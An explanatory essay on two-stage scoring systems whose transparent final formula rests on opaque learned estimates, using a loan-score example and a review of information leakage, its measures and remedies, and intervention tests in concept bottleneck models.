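# Transparent final layers over opaque estimates: what they make auditable and where the opacity goes

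## Two-stage systems and the places where opacity can sit

A scoring system turns information about a person or case into a number that somebody then acts on. Banks score loan applicants, hospitals score patients for the risk of complications, and some courts score defendants for the risk of reoffending. Many of these systems work in two stages. First, a machine-learning model reduces raw data, such as bank statements, scans or written notes, to a few estimates with ordinary names. Then a sum, a short formula or a decision table combines the estimates into a score. The sum is easy to follow, but the machine-learning model may hold millions of learned values whose joint effect nobody can follow, including its engineers. Some designers present such systems as transparent from end to end, while critics reply that the opacity has only moved to an earlier stage.

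Let x be the raw data about one case. The upstream model g is learned and turns x into intermediate estimates, z = g(x), each of which usually has a human-readable name. The final layer f combines the estimates into the score, f(z). Some inputs to f may be recorded facts, which g passes along unchanged. Longer chains also exist. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) represents a series of models as a composition of any number of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input.

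Researchers keep building two-stage systems. In concept bottleneck models, the best-studied family, the upstream model predicts named concepts and the final layer predicts the outcome from them. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that extra information often leaks through the concepts. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) have a language model answer ten yes/no questions about each case and feed the answers to a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. In *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, Carlson (2025) has a language model assign a contribution to each component of a clinical note, and the contributions add up to the prediction.

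An invented loan system shows the structure at its smallest:

score = 300 + 200a + 100b

Here a is an upstream model's estimate of the probability that the applicant has a steady income, and b is the share of past bills that the applicant paid on time. The lender approves scores of 500 and above. An applicant with a = 0.4 and b = 0.9 gets 300 + 80 + 90 = 470, and the lender refuses her. She can use the formula to work out that she needed 110 points from a, so an estimate of 110/200 = 0.55 would have been enough. A perfect payment record would have raised her score only to 480. The refusal therefore depends on a, but she cannot learn from the formula why a is 0.4. Lenders can use similar estimates in practice, since commentary on US credit card rules from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, allows card issuers to rely on a statistically sound model that estimates a consumer's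 income.

### Secrecy, complexity and the person looking

Opacity here means that a given person cannot find out or follow why a system gave its output. One of its two sources is secrecy. If a lender keeps the numbers 200 and 100 in a locked drawer, they are hidden from the applicant but not from the clerk with the key. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases like this, where the institution could find out its reasons but does not give them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that this barrier is a policy choice, and ordinary legal reform can remove it by requiring disclosure or giving auditors access.

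A court can order a lender to disclose g, but disclosure does not remove the opacity that comes from complexity. Reviewers may understand each component of a system and still be overwhelmed by the number of components and their combinations. If the lender published every parameter of g, the applicant would still not understand where her 0.4 came from, and very likely neither would the lender's own analysts. Müller reserves the name "standard" opacity for this condition, in which even the experts do not know.

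Both sources depend on who is looking. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) adopts a definition from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all the elements of the system that matter for explaining it. On this view, no system is opaque in itself. Zednik uses a loan-risk system to show how the relevant elements differ between agents. A teller who types in the application needs to know what the fields mean and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the system needs the learned parameters, or the patterns they jointly encode. The applicant and the regulator want other things. Developers usually have the parameter values and still ask for explanations, so having g is not enough even for them. Müller would add that the refused applicant wants a justification, meaning reasons that somebody could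 defend, and a causal history of the number 0.4 might not give her one.

Humphreys' phrase "at a particular time" matters for two-stage systems. *Update Opacity* (2026) examines systems that return different outputs for the same input after an update, leaving users unable to explain the change. If the lender retrained g in March, the same bank statements might yield 0.4 in February and 0.55 in April. The applicant would then pass, even though f had not changed. *Update Opacity* also notes that users may be unable to make use of the access they formally have. For example, a clinician in acute care may be entitled to read the update documentation but have no realistic chance of doing so.

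### What a readable formula needs from its inputs

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) separates three meanings of transparency. A model has simulatability if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It has decomposability if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure, for instance whether one can prove that training will reach a unique solution. The loan formula easily meets the first condition. Decomposability is more demanding because each input must be interpretable on its own, which rules out some models with heavily engineered or anonymous features. The input b meets this requirement. The input a has a plain name but not a clear meaning, since one reader may take "steady income" to mean a salaried job and another to mean deposits of similar size every month,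 and f does not specify which is meant.

Lipton also observes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which tend to work on raw or lightly processed data. So a designer who keeps f simple may have to make g more complex. This is only a tendency, and it will not hold where a few recorded facts predict the outcome well. Where it does hold, f can be readable only because a less readable g has already done the complex processing.

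*Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) allows a model to use transformed features if the transformation is itself understandable, or if someone can map the features back to the original data in terms people follow. The input a would qualify if the lender could say which facts in the bank statements produced it. But the mapping may not make the features understandable. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) cautions that a person can learn which features of the world a model tracks, and what each unit contributes to tracking them, and still find the features inscrutable or gerrymandered.

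Features can confuse users even when people have chosen them and worded them in ordinary language. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) worked with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. These screeners saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which came from a linear regression on more than 400 such features. In the user studies, most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, and little from the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as the family's receipt of food aid, seemed to the screeners unrelated to abuse. Zytek and colleagues conclude that models are "only as interpretable as their features". The system had no learned upstream estimates, which in a two-stage system add to this difficulty.

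Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, turn the point into a general argument about models that their makers call interpretable by design. They argue that the label presupposes an observer, usually one with technical training and knowledge of the field. A small decision tree is transparent to a statistician, but people who look at a drawing of a tree tend to pick the feature at its root as the most important one, which may be wrong. Interpretability depends as much on the data as on the audience. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a sparse linear model trained on complex embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents a text or an image. The model is still simple in form, but it is no longer interpretable, and reasoning about its weights doesn't help much. They conclude that transparency is necessary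 but not sufficient for comprehension. Their position paper reports no experiments of its own, but the child-welfare studies fit its argument well.

Even so, one can prefer a readable final layer to none. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) starts from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case against explaining black boxes after the fact. He distinguishes strong interpretability by design, which uses simple models throughout, from a moderate kind that combines deep learning with readable parts. He doubts that simple models can compete on medical images, and he defends the moderate kind, which includes most two-stage systems with a learned g. Grote concedes that the boundary between moderate interpretability and added-on explanation is blurry, because it is unclear what changes when a designer builds an explanatory map into a network's last layers instead of placing it on top.

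### Four places where opacity can remain

Even when f is visible, opacity can remain in the inputs, the origin of the weights, the outcome the builders trained the system to predict, and how people use the score.

The inputs are the obvious place for opacity. Chen and colleagues simulated a bank whose risk model used the bank's own data along with a fraud score and a credit score, each from a separate learned model. In an explanation of the bank's model alone, the two scores ranked as extremely important, which is true but of little use to an applicant. The researchers then extended the attribution back through the models that produced the scores. They found that the fraud score depended on the time since the customer's oldest account opened, and the credit score on the time since the last delinquency.

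The same arithmetic applies to the loan. The refused applicant's a of 0.4 is 0.3 below that of a reference applicant at 0.7, which lowers her score by 60 points. If an analysis of g attributes 0.2 of that 0.3 to irregular deposits, then irregular deposits account for 40 of the 60 points. This partly answers her question about the 0.4. But if separate companies own the models, all of them have to cooperate and use the same reference cases, and Chen and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee the formal properties of exact attribution. An attribution also shows only what moved the estimate, not whether her income is in fact steady.

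The formula shows the weights but not where they came from. A committee may have chosen 200 and 100, or a regression on past loans may have produced them, and an auditor would ask different questions in each case. A fitted weight also depends on which other features are in the model. In Lipton's example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Likewise, a fitted weight of 200 is what steady income received when b was the only other feature, not a measure of its importance in general. In the system of Butler and colleagues, a search also chooses the features. Over fifteen rounds, a language model proposes new sets of ten, and the program adopts a set only when it improves accuracy in cross-validation. Each published coefficient therefore depends on which nine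 other features ended up in the set.

A score can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Lipton describes a model that predicted death from pneumonia and assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma, probably because they had received more aggressive treatment. The pattern correctly described who died under existing care, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed treatment could have withheld the care that kept those patients alive. Someone checking the arithmetic would find no error. The loan system can have this problem at both stages, because g has its own training target. If its builders counted an income as steady only when a salary arrived for twelve consecutive months, a prosperous freelancer will get a low value of a, even though every later step will be correct.

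The people who compute a score often don't decide how it is used. The cut-off of 500 is not part of f, and the lender could change it at any time. In the US mortgage market, Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed minimum credit scores in November 2025 for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter, the company's automated system. The minimum had been 620, according to *Fannie Mae updates Selling Guide, removes minimum credit score* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, and for loan files created from 16 November eligibility depends instead on the system's internal analysis of risk factors. A sole borrower with a score of 610 would have been ineligible before the change and might have qualified after it, even though the score and the way its makers compute it stayed the same. The change may well have helped such borrowers, but it also replaced a threshold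 that anyone could read with an analysis internal to the system.

### Audit, and two positions on the final layer

An audit compares a system with a stated standard and reports the evidence. The same system can meet one standard and fail another. An auditor with the loan formula can confirm the 470 in a minute, but checking the 0.4 requires evidence about the applicant's income from outside the system.

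One view is that a readable final layer makes a system accountable, because the people it affects get reasons they can dispute and somebody has to answer for those reasons. Butler and colleagues claim "end-to-end transparency" because a practitioner can inspect the ten feature definitions, the yes/no values for the case and the coefficients. Their credit-risk features partly support the claim. One feature is whether the applicant's revolving debt exceeds 40 percent of the credit limit, and a credit officer can check that in the credit report, whatever value the language model gave. No one can look up the loan applicant's a in this way.

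The opposing position is that a readable final layer only moves the opacity upstream. Butler and colleagues accept its main premise, warning that a miscalibrated language model can corrupt otherwise transparent logic and that its answers need separate validation. Practitioners cannot inspect the reason for any of those answers.

In Butler and colleagues' credit-risk test, a language model that classified applicants directly was right 50.7 percent of the time and put 81 percent of a balanced test set in the at-risk class. The ten-feature system was right 69.0 percent of the time, and its results were far more even across the two classes. Butler and colleagues credit the readable layer with exposing the bias, but anyone could detect it in a black box by counting how many applicants it classifies as at risk. The layer does let a reviewer ask which of the ten answers was wrong for a particular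 refused applicant, but this is useful only if someone can establish the right answer without relying on the upstream model.

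## How extra information passes through intermediate estimates

Researchers have repeatedly found leakage in concept bottleneck models, meaning that an intermediate estimate contains information beyond the concept in its name. These models are a good place to look for leakage because their training data include a true value for every named concept, which researchers can compare with the estimates. People who check an intermediate estimate against the facts tend to assume that it contains only the named concept.

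### The architecture and what it promised

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) described the version that most later work builds on. Each training case consists of the raw input x (such as an X-ray), a list c of concept labels, and the outcome y. The upstream model g (the concept encoder) produces one estimate per concept, and the final layer f (the label predictor) receives only these estimates. An engineer can convert an ordinary neural network to this form by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and adding a second training target for that layer.

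Training reduces two losses, which are numbers that measure error. The concept loss L_C measures how far the estimates g(x) are from the labels c, and the task loss L_Y measures how far the prediction is from y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c) and separately fits f to the true labels by minimising L_Y(f(c), y). The final layer receives estimates only once the system is in use.
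- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then freezes it and fits f to its estimates by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c), where λ sets how heavily concept errors count. With λ near zero the result is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

The tests used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

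| Training | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square, grades 0 to 3) | Birds assigned to the wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays and reduced it by a few points on the birds, and the models got only about 3 percent of the bird attributes wrong. The design was meant to explain predictions in a radiologist's own terms, for example that the model would not have predicted severe arthritis if it had not estimated that the joint space was too narrow. A radiologist could also overwrite an estimate she knew was wrong.

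Koh and colleagues took low concept error as a sign that the estimates matched the true concepts. Joint training can predict better, they suggested, because it lets the model's version of the concepts change in whatever way helps the prediction. A changed concept may no longer be the one the radiologist has in mind.

### Odd and even digits without fours or fives

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues built a task in which the concepts should be useless. The task was to classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, as odd or even. They removed all fours and fives and used equal numbers of odd and even digits. The two concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". Both were false for every image, so a model given only the true concept values could get no more than 50 percent right.

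The researchers trained the system sequentially, so the upstream model learned its two concepts without any information about odd and even. A second network then learned to predict odd or even from the two concept probabilities alone. It was right 69 percent of the time on new images.

This happens because a classifier draws a boundary between "four" and "not four" in the space of possible images, and the probability it gives an image depends on how far the image is from that boundary. Two digits that are both plainly not fours can therefore receive different probabilities, and the difference contains information about their shapes. Mahinpei and colleagues traced this to the images' first principal component, the single direction along which they vary most. The component had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is 4" output and −0.67 with the "is 5" output. It was enough on its own to predict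 whether a digit was odd or even with 86 percent accuracy, so the two outputs had passed on some information useful for that prediction.

The same thing could happen with the estimate a in the loan formula. Suppose neither of two applicants has a steady income. The upstream model might give one 0.1 and the other 0.4, because the second applicant's bank statements show fewer overdrafts and so look more like those of salaried people. The formula would then give the second applicant 60 more points for steady income, even though neither applicant has one.

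The researchers then replaced the concepts with random ones, to rule out the possibility that the experiment had worked because fours and fives have something to do with other digits. They defined each new concept as lying on one side of a random plane in the space of images, which means nothing to a person. On a balanced set of zeros, ones, sixes and sevens, ten such concepts predicted odd or even with 73.3 percent accuracy as yes-or-no values and 82.7 percent as probabilities. With a hundred concepts, the figures were 78.3 and 92.4 percent. A similar network working directly from the pixels reached 99 percent, so the hundred meaningless probabilities had passed on most of the information in the image.

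### A missing concept

Real concept lists are rarely complete, and another of their experiments tested an incomplete one. The researchers drew three independent random numbers for each case and set the outcome to "yes" if at least two were positive. The natural concepts are whether the first, second and third numbers are positive. They gave a jointly trained model only the first two of these concepts, along with input features computed from all three numbers.

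They measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A network that received the true labels of the first two concepts reached an AUC of 0.875, the highest it could have reached. The two labels agree half the time, and then they determine the outcome. When they disagree, the outcome depends on the third number. A positive and a negative case tie only if the labels disagree in both cases, which happens in a quarter of pairs. AUC counts each tie as half a correct ranking, so the best possible value is 1 − (1/4 × 1/2) = 0.875.

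The concept bottleneck model reached 0.999, so information about the third number must have passed through the estimates of the other two. The researchers found that each estimate predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent. Even when the model included all three concepts, each estimate predicted the others with an AUC above 0.6.

Adding an unlabelled unit to capture the missing concept did not reliably fix the problem, because what the unit learned varied from one training run to the next. The researchers also tried concept whitening, which removes correlations between concepts during training, but they could still predict any concept from any unit, because uncorrelated quantities can still share information.

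### Definitions of leakage

The usual definitions rest on mutual information. I(A; B) is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero when the two are independent. H(B), the entropy of B, is the uncertainty before one knows anything else. Let zᵢ be the estimate of concept i and cᵢ its true label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, distinguishes two kinds of leakage:

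task leakage: I(zᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

inter-concept leakage: I(zᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ)

The comparison with the true label is needed because a good concept is supposed to be informative about the outcome. In the three-number task, the outcome has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing that the first number is positive makes "yes" three times as likely as "no", which provides about 0.19 bits of information about the outcome. An estimate of the first concept that provides more than this has task leakage. The true labels of the first and third concepts share no information, so an estimate of the first that helps predict the third has inter-concept leakage.

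Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the two ideas into scores between 0 and 1:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(zᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(zᵢ; zⱼ)/√(H(zᵢ)H(zⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage and ICL for interconcept leakage. ICL compares two estimates, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga's inequality compares an estimate with a true label. Both scores have a minimum of zero, because a negative difference means the model has learned the concept badly.

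Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a single quantity for all the concepts together:

I(y; z | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | z, c)

This is the information the estimates add about the outcome for someone who already knows every true concept label. In the three-number task with one concept missing, the two true labels leave half a bit of uncertainty about the outcome, and an AUC of 0.999 means that the estimates removed most of it.

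CTL and the conditional measure can disagree. If the estimate of one concept copies another concept on the list, CTL may rise while the conditional measure stays at zero, because the full list already contains the copied concept. Conversely, CTL is zero and the conditional measure is positive when a poor estimate contains a little extra information but is still less informative than the true label. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines task leakage as I(Y; X | C) > 0, which doesn't involve the estimates. This condition holds when the raw input contains information about the outcome that the concepts lack, which Espinosa Zarlenga would call an incomplete concept list. When the list is incomplete, leakage can add information about the outcome, but a particular model doesn't necessarily use it.

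In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) use a cruder measure that needs only accuracy: how many percentage points more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. In the odd-and-even experiment, the difference is 69 − 50 = 19 points. A model can leak without exceeding that predictor's accuracy, however, if other errors lower its own.

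The information measures are hard to compute because the estimates are continuous and nobody knows their exact distribution. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the outcome from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the estimates, then compare their errors. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the results mostly changed in the right direction. A few were negative, which the true quantity cannot be, so small differences between models probably mean little.

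Concept accuracy is no substitute for these measures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models with concept accuracies of 99.3 and 99.5 percent and almost equal outcome accuracy. When they fed the true concept labels into each final layer, outcome accuracy did not fall for the first model but fell by 30 percentage points for the second. The low concept error that Koh and colleagues reported therefore does not rule out a lot of leakage.

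### Why ordinary training forms no bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the problem to the training objective. The concept loss falls when an estimate is sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information about its concept, but no term in the objective makes the estimate minimal, meaning free of everything else. In the worst case, an estimate could encode the entire input and still satisfy the concept loss, as long as the concept can be recovered from it. Even a single number can hold extra information, because any value above 0.5 may count as "yes", which leaves the later decimal places free to encode something else.

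Whenever the concepts do not fully determine the outcome, training can lower the task loss by encoding extra information about the input in the intermediate estimates. Sequential training removes this benefit, but the odd-and-even experiment shows that the estimates can still carry such information.

Almudévar and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Shapes3D, a collection of simple computer-drawn scenes. The task was to name an object's shape, and they chose concepts that carry little information about shape. A standard concept bottleneck model named the shape correctly 100 percent of the time. Its concept layer also removed about 18 percent of the uncertainty about floor and wall colour, which were not on the concept list, and about 21 percent of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

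Parisini and colleagues looked for the conditions that increase leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons. Increasing λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and beyond a certain point training began to fail. When the true relation between concepts and outcome was not a weighted sum, a linear final layer led to more leakage in seven of nine comparisons, because training had distorted the estimates until a sum of them gave the right answer. Lipton observed that linear models often need this kind of feature engineering, but here it happens inside g, and the altered features keep the names of the original concepts.

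### Yes-or-no concepts

A direct remedy is to round every estimate to yes or no before it reaches the final layer. Researchers call the rounded estimates hard concepts and the unrounded probabilities soft concepts. Rounding turns both 0.93 and 0.97 into "yes", which removes any information carried by the difference between them. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for models with hard concepts on all their datasets.

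Simple rounding removes leakage, but it also discards the doubt that a probability can legitimately express. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to remove the leakage and keep the doubt by using Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with random parts switched off, and rounding the concept predictions to yes or no. On artificial data with uninformative concepts, unrounded estimates produced high accuracy that could only have come from leakage, while the rounded versions fell to about 50 percent, as they should. The repeated runs did better than plain rounding on data where doubt about a concept was informative, but brought no gain on a digit task.

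Rounding estimates to yes or no can leave extra information in them. The hundred random planes still predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78.3 percent accuracy after rounding. By Parisini and colleagues' formula, this would not count as leakage, because the true labels of those concepts contain the information. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does count it, as leakage through irrelevant concepts. Under either definition, a person reading the hundred meaningless answers learns nothing about why the digit is odd. Errors can also leak information, because if an upstream model wrongly answers "yes" more often for people who later default, a final layer fitted to its answers can use those mistakes. The same could happen with the yes/no answers that language models supply in systems like that of Butler and colleagues.

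Hard models also tend to lose accuracy, partly because the basic version treats the concepts as independent of one another given the image. But a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat. In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed autoregressive concept models, which use such patterns by predicting the concepts in a fixed order and taking earlier predictions into account in each new one. The final layer still receives only yes-or-no values, so the extra accuracy comes from predicting the concepts better as a group.

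The autoregressive model's gain over a plain hard one varies by dataset. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) lists accuracies of 69.2 and 67.3 percent, respectively, on bird species, and 68.9 and 68.8 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The autoregressive results come from an earlier study, so small differences may reflect the set-up. The fixed order is also awkward when a person corrects a concept, because the correction directly updates only later concepts.

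Almudévar and colleagues found about as much outside information in the upstream layer of an autoregressive model as in that of a standard one. Yet on Shapes3D the autoregressive model's accuracy was only 29.7 percent, against the standard model's 100, because the yes-or-no step kept that information from reaching the prediction. What reaches the prediction is what matters to a reader of the final layer, and the low accuracy shows how little information the chosen concepts carry about shape.

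### Penalties and restricted connections

Almudévar and colleagues prefer to remove the extra information from the estimates themselves. They add a third term to the training objective that penalises I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information an estimate contains about the input beyond its own concept. A small extra component predicts the estimate from the true concept label alone, and training penalises the gap between this prediction and the estimate. This pushes all the "yes" cases of a concept towards one value and the "no" cases towards another.

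In the simple scenes, the strongest penalty reduced the measured information about attributes off the concept list to zero, and accuracy on shape fell from 100 to 30.1 percent. The penalty had less effect on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the share of uncertainty about unlisted attributes that the concept layer removed fell only from 18.5 to 17.6 percent. On the birds, it fell from 3.8 to 2.4 percent, while accuracy on species dropped from 77.6 to 73.5 percent. Concept accuracy barely changed in either case. The penalty is therefore a partial remedy for realistic images, and designers have to choose its strength without directly measuring the information that remains, because real data have no labels for unlisted attributes.

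Kalampalikis and colleagues have an expert draw a graph of the permitted links between concepts and outcomes, and they report less leakage as a result. In a clothing task, for example, the class "T-shirt" may depend only on the concept "tops". The graph prevents irrelevant concepts from influencing an outcome and gives a reviewer less to check. In principle, though, a soft estimate on a permitted link can still contain information beyond the concept it is named for.

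Other designers accept that their concept list is incomplete and add a side channel, which passes extra unnamed numbers to the final layer. This restores accuracy, but part of each prediction then can't be traced to a named concept. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful when concepts are missing.

### Random strings and shuffled labels

Recent systems often don't use human concept labels. Instead, a language model proposes a list of phrases, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each phrase matches an image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these systems have a structural defect. An image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, h. One matrix, A, turns h into concept scores, and a second matrix, B, turns those into class scores. The result, B(Ah), equals (BA)h, which is a single linear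 step, so the system can behave like an ordinary linear classifier on h, whatever the concepts are called.

Tapli and colleagues tested this by replacing the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. In both cases, linear models still exceeded 85 percent accuracy on a set of photographs in 100 classes. To stop the two matrices from merging, they insert a non-linear step into the concept encoder. This step cannot fully prevent leakage, because the upstream model in the odd-and-even experiment was already non-linear.

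The newest comparison is in Park's paper from the end of November 2026. Park's model assumes that each image belongs, with some probability, to one of several hidden classes, each with a typical combination of concepts. In a set of portraits, for instance, earrings and a necklace tend to occur together because both belong to a dressed-up appearance. The final layer receives yes-or-no values, as in a hard model. Because the design models the links between concepts, Park wanted to know whether it created a new route for leakage.

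The test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and then retrains each model. The labels keep their overall frequencies and their pattern of occurring together, but they no longer have anything to do with the images they are attached to. A model whose predictions depend on what the concepts mean should fall to chance. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and so a chance level of 1 percent, Park found the following accuracies:

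| Model | Accuracy with shuffled concept labels |
|---|---|
| Latent class | 1.0% |
| Hard | 1.0% |
| Stochastic (random concept scores that can vary together) | 5.0% |
| Label-free (continuous scores based on CLIP) | 65.3% |

The label-free model was about as accurate with shuffled labels as with real ones. Its concept layer and final layer are both linear, so the defect Tapli and colleagues describe is a likely explanation. The comparison somewhat disadvantages this model, because Park had to switch off a filter that would otherwise have removed every concept. For the latent class and hard models, the result is good evidence that they do not use meaningless concepts to carry other information. It does not show how much other information a model trained on real labels adds to partly informative concepts.

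### Reading the weights

A large weight in the final layer can reflect extra information carried by an estimate rather than the importance of the concept being estimated. Suppose the lender fitted the weights in the loan formula to past loans, and people with and without steady incomes had repaid equally often. A regression on the true income labels would have given steady income a weight near zero. A regression on the estimates could still give it a weight of 200 if the upstream model had let in information about overdrafts and overdrafts predicted default. The formula would look the same as if steady income itself predicted repayment, so a reader would conclude that the bank cares about steady income.

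Mahinpei and colleagues observed a distortion of this kind in the three-number task. The true rule is a majority vote, so the three concepts count equally, but the learned final layer made the first one look more important than it was. They warn against inferring a concept's importance this way in medicine, because a predicted probability of increased tremors may be an excellent predictor of Parkinson's disease in a model even if tremors and the disease are not strongly correlated in the data. A small weight can also mislead, since information about one concept may reach the prediction through the estimate of another.

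Independent training avoids part of the problem because it fits the final layer's weights to the true labels, so the weights describe how those labels relate to the outcome. But it was among the less accurate options on the bird photographs, and in use the final layer still multiplies its weights by the estimates, including any extra information they contain. With sequential or joint training and soft estimates, a large weight shows only that something in the estimate helps predict the outcome, as random strings did in the linear models of Tapli and colleagues.

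## Correcting an intermediate estimate by hand as a test

A reader cannot tell from the weights alone whether the final layer responds to a concept or to something else in its estimate. An experiment that researchers call an intervention can help. A person replaces the estimate with the true value, leaves the other inputs unchanged and runs the final layer again. In the loan system, a clerk who has seen the refused applicant's payslips could replace a = 0.4 with a = 1. The applicant's score would rise from 470 to 300 + 200 + 90 = 590, and the lender would approve her.

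The same test applies to the knee X-rays. Suppose the upstream model's estimates include a bone spur on the inner side of the thigh bone, and the final layer returns an arthritis grade of 2.0. A radiologist sees on the image that the supposed spur is an artefact. She sets that estimate to the value for "no spur" and keeps the other nine. The final layer recomputes the grade from the ten numbers and returns, say, 1.1. If the specialists who read the X-ray recorded a grade of 1, the correction cuts the error from 1.0 to 0.1.

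Espinosa Zarlenga calls this an "operational test" of whether a model uses its concepts correctly. If the final layer uses each concept as named, true values should bring its output closer to the truth. If the output does not move, the final layer was ignoring the estimate. If the output gets worse, the final layer may have relied on something in the estimate that the true value lacks. A single case proves little, because two errors can cancel out and correcting one of them then exposes the other. Researchers therefore average over many cases. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, define intervenability as the average loss before correction minus the average loss after it:

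intervenability = E[L_Y(f(z), y) − L_Y(f(z′), y)]

Here z′ is the set of estimates after the corrections, and a positive value means that they helped.

The test shows how the model's prediction depends on an estimate, but not whether the feature being estimated causes the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling may improve the predicted grade, although reducing the swelling itself would not change the disease.

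### Early results on X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by replacing the model's concept estimates with the recorded labels. They corrected the concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one that had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten reduced the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With squared error as the loss, that is an intervenability of roughly 0.08.

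Without corrections, the independently trained model did slightly worse than the others, but it had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct. Its final layer had learned from true concept labels, so corrected inputs looked like its training data. A joint model that gave the concept loss very little weight (λ = 0.01) got slightly worse when the researchers supplied true values. Corrections also helped less when the final layer was linear than when it was a small neural network, though the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference. It is awkward for two-stage systems because a linear final layer is the kind that people can read.

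A correction also requires choosing which numbers stand for "yes" and "no". In most of the bird models, the final layer received unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so the researchers set a corrected score to the 95th percentile of its training values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, but before any corrections it misidentified 22.4 percent of the birds, compared with 19.9 percent for the usual joint model.

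Even a clear pass doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary use, because the test replaces its estimates with true values. If a clerk corrects the estimates for the two loan applicants without steady incomes from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0, both get the same points for income, as the formula suggests. But the leak remains for every applicant whose estimate nobody checks.

### The case for some leakage

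Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage on practical grounds. Concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need. A model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will make mistakes however well it predicts the other concepts. Few users would accept the loss of accuracy that comes with forbidding all leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes letting the missing information through in a form that keeps corrections effective, and calls this benign leakage.

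The definition is easiest to state for a hybrid model, whose upstream part passes on the named estimates z together with a set of unnamed numbers r. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

localization: I(y; zᵢ | r, z₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means "all except concept i". Sufficiency requires the unnamed numbers to contain whatever the image reveals about the outcome beyond the true concepts. Almudévar and colleagues used "sufficient" in a different sense. Localization requires each named estimate to add as much to the other inputs as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the unnamed numbers also encoded wing colour, the named estimate of wing colour would add almost nothing, and overwriting it might not change the prediction. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a side channel prevents clean intervention on a single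 concept.

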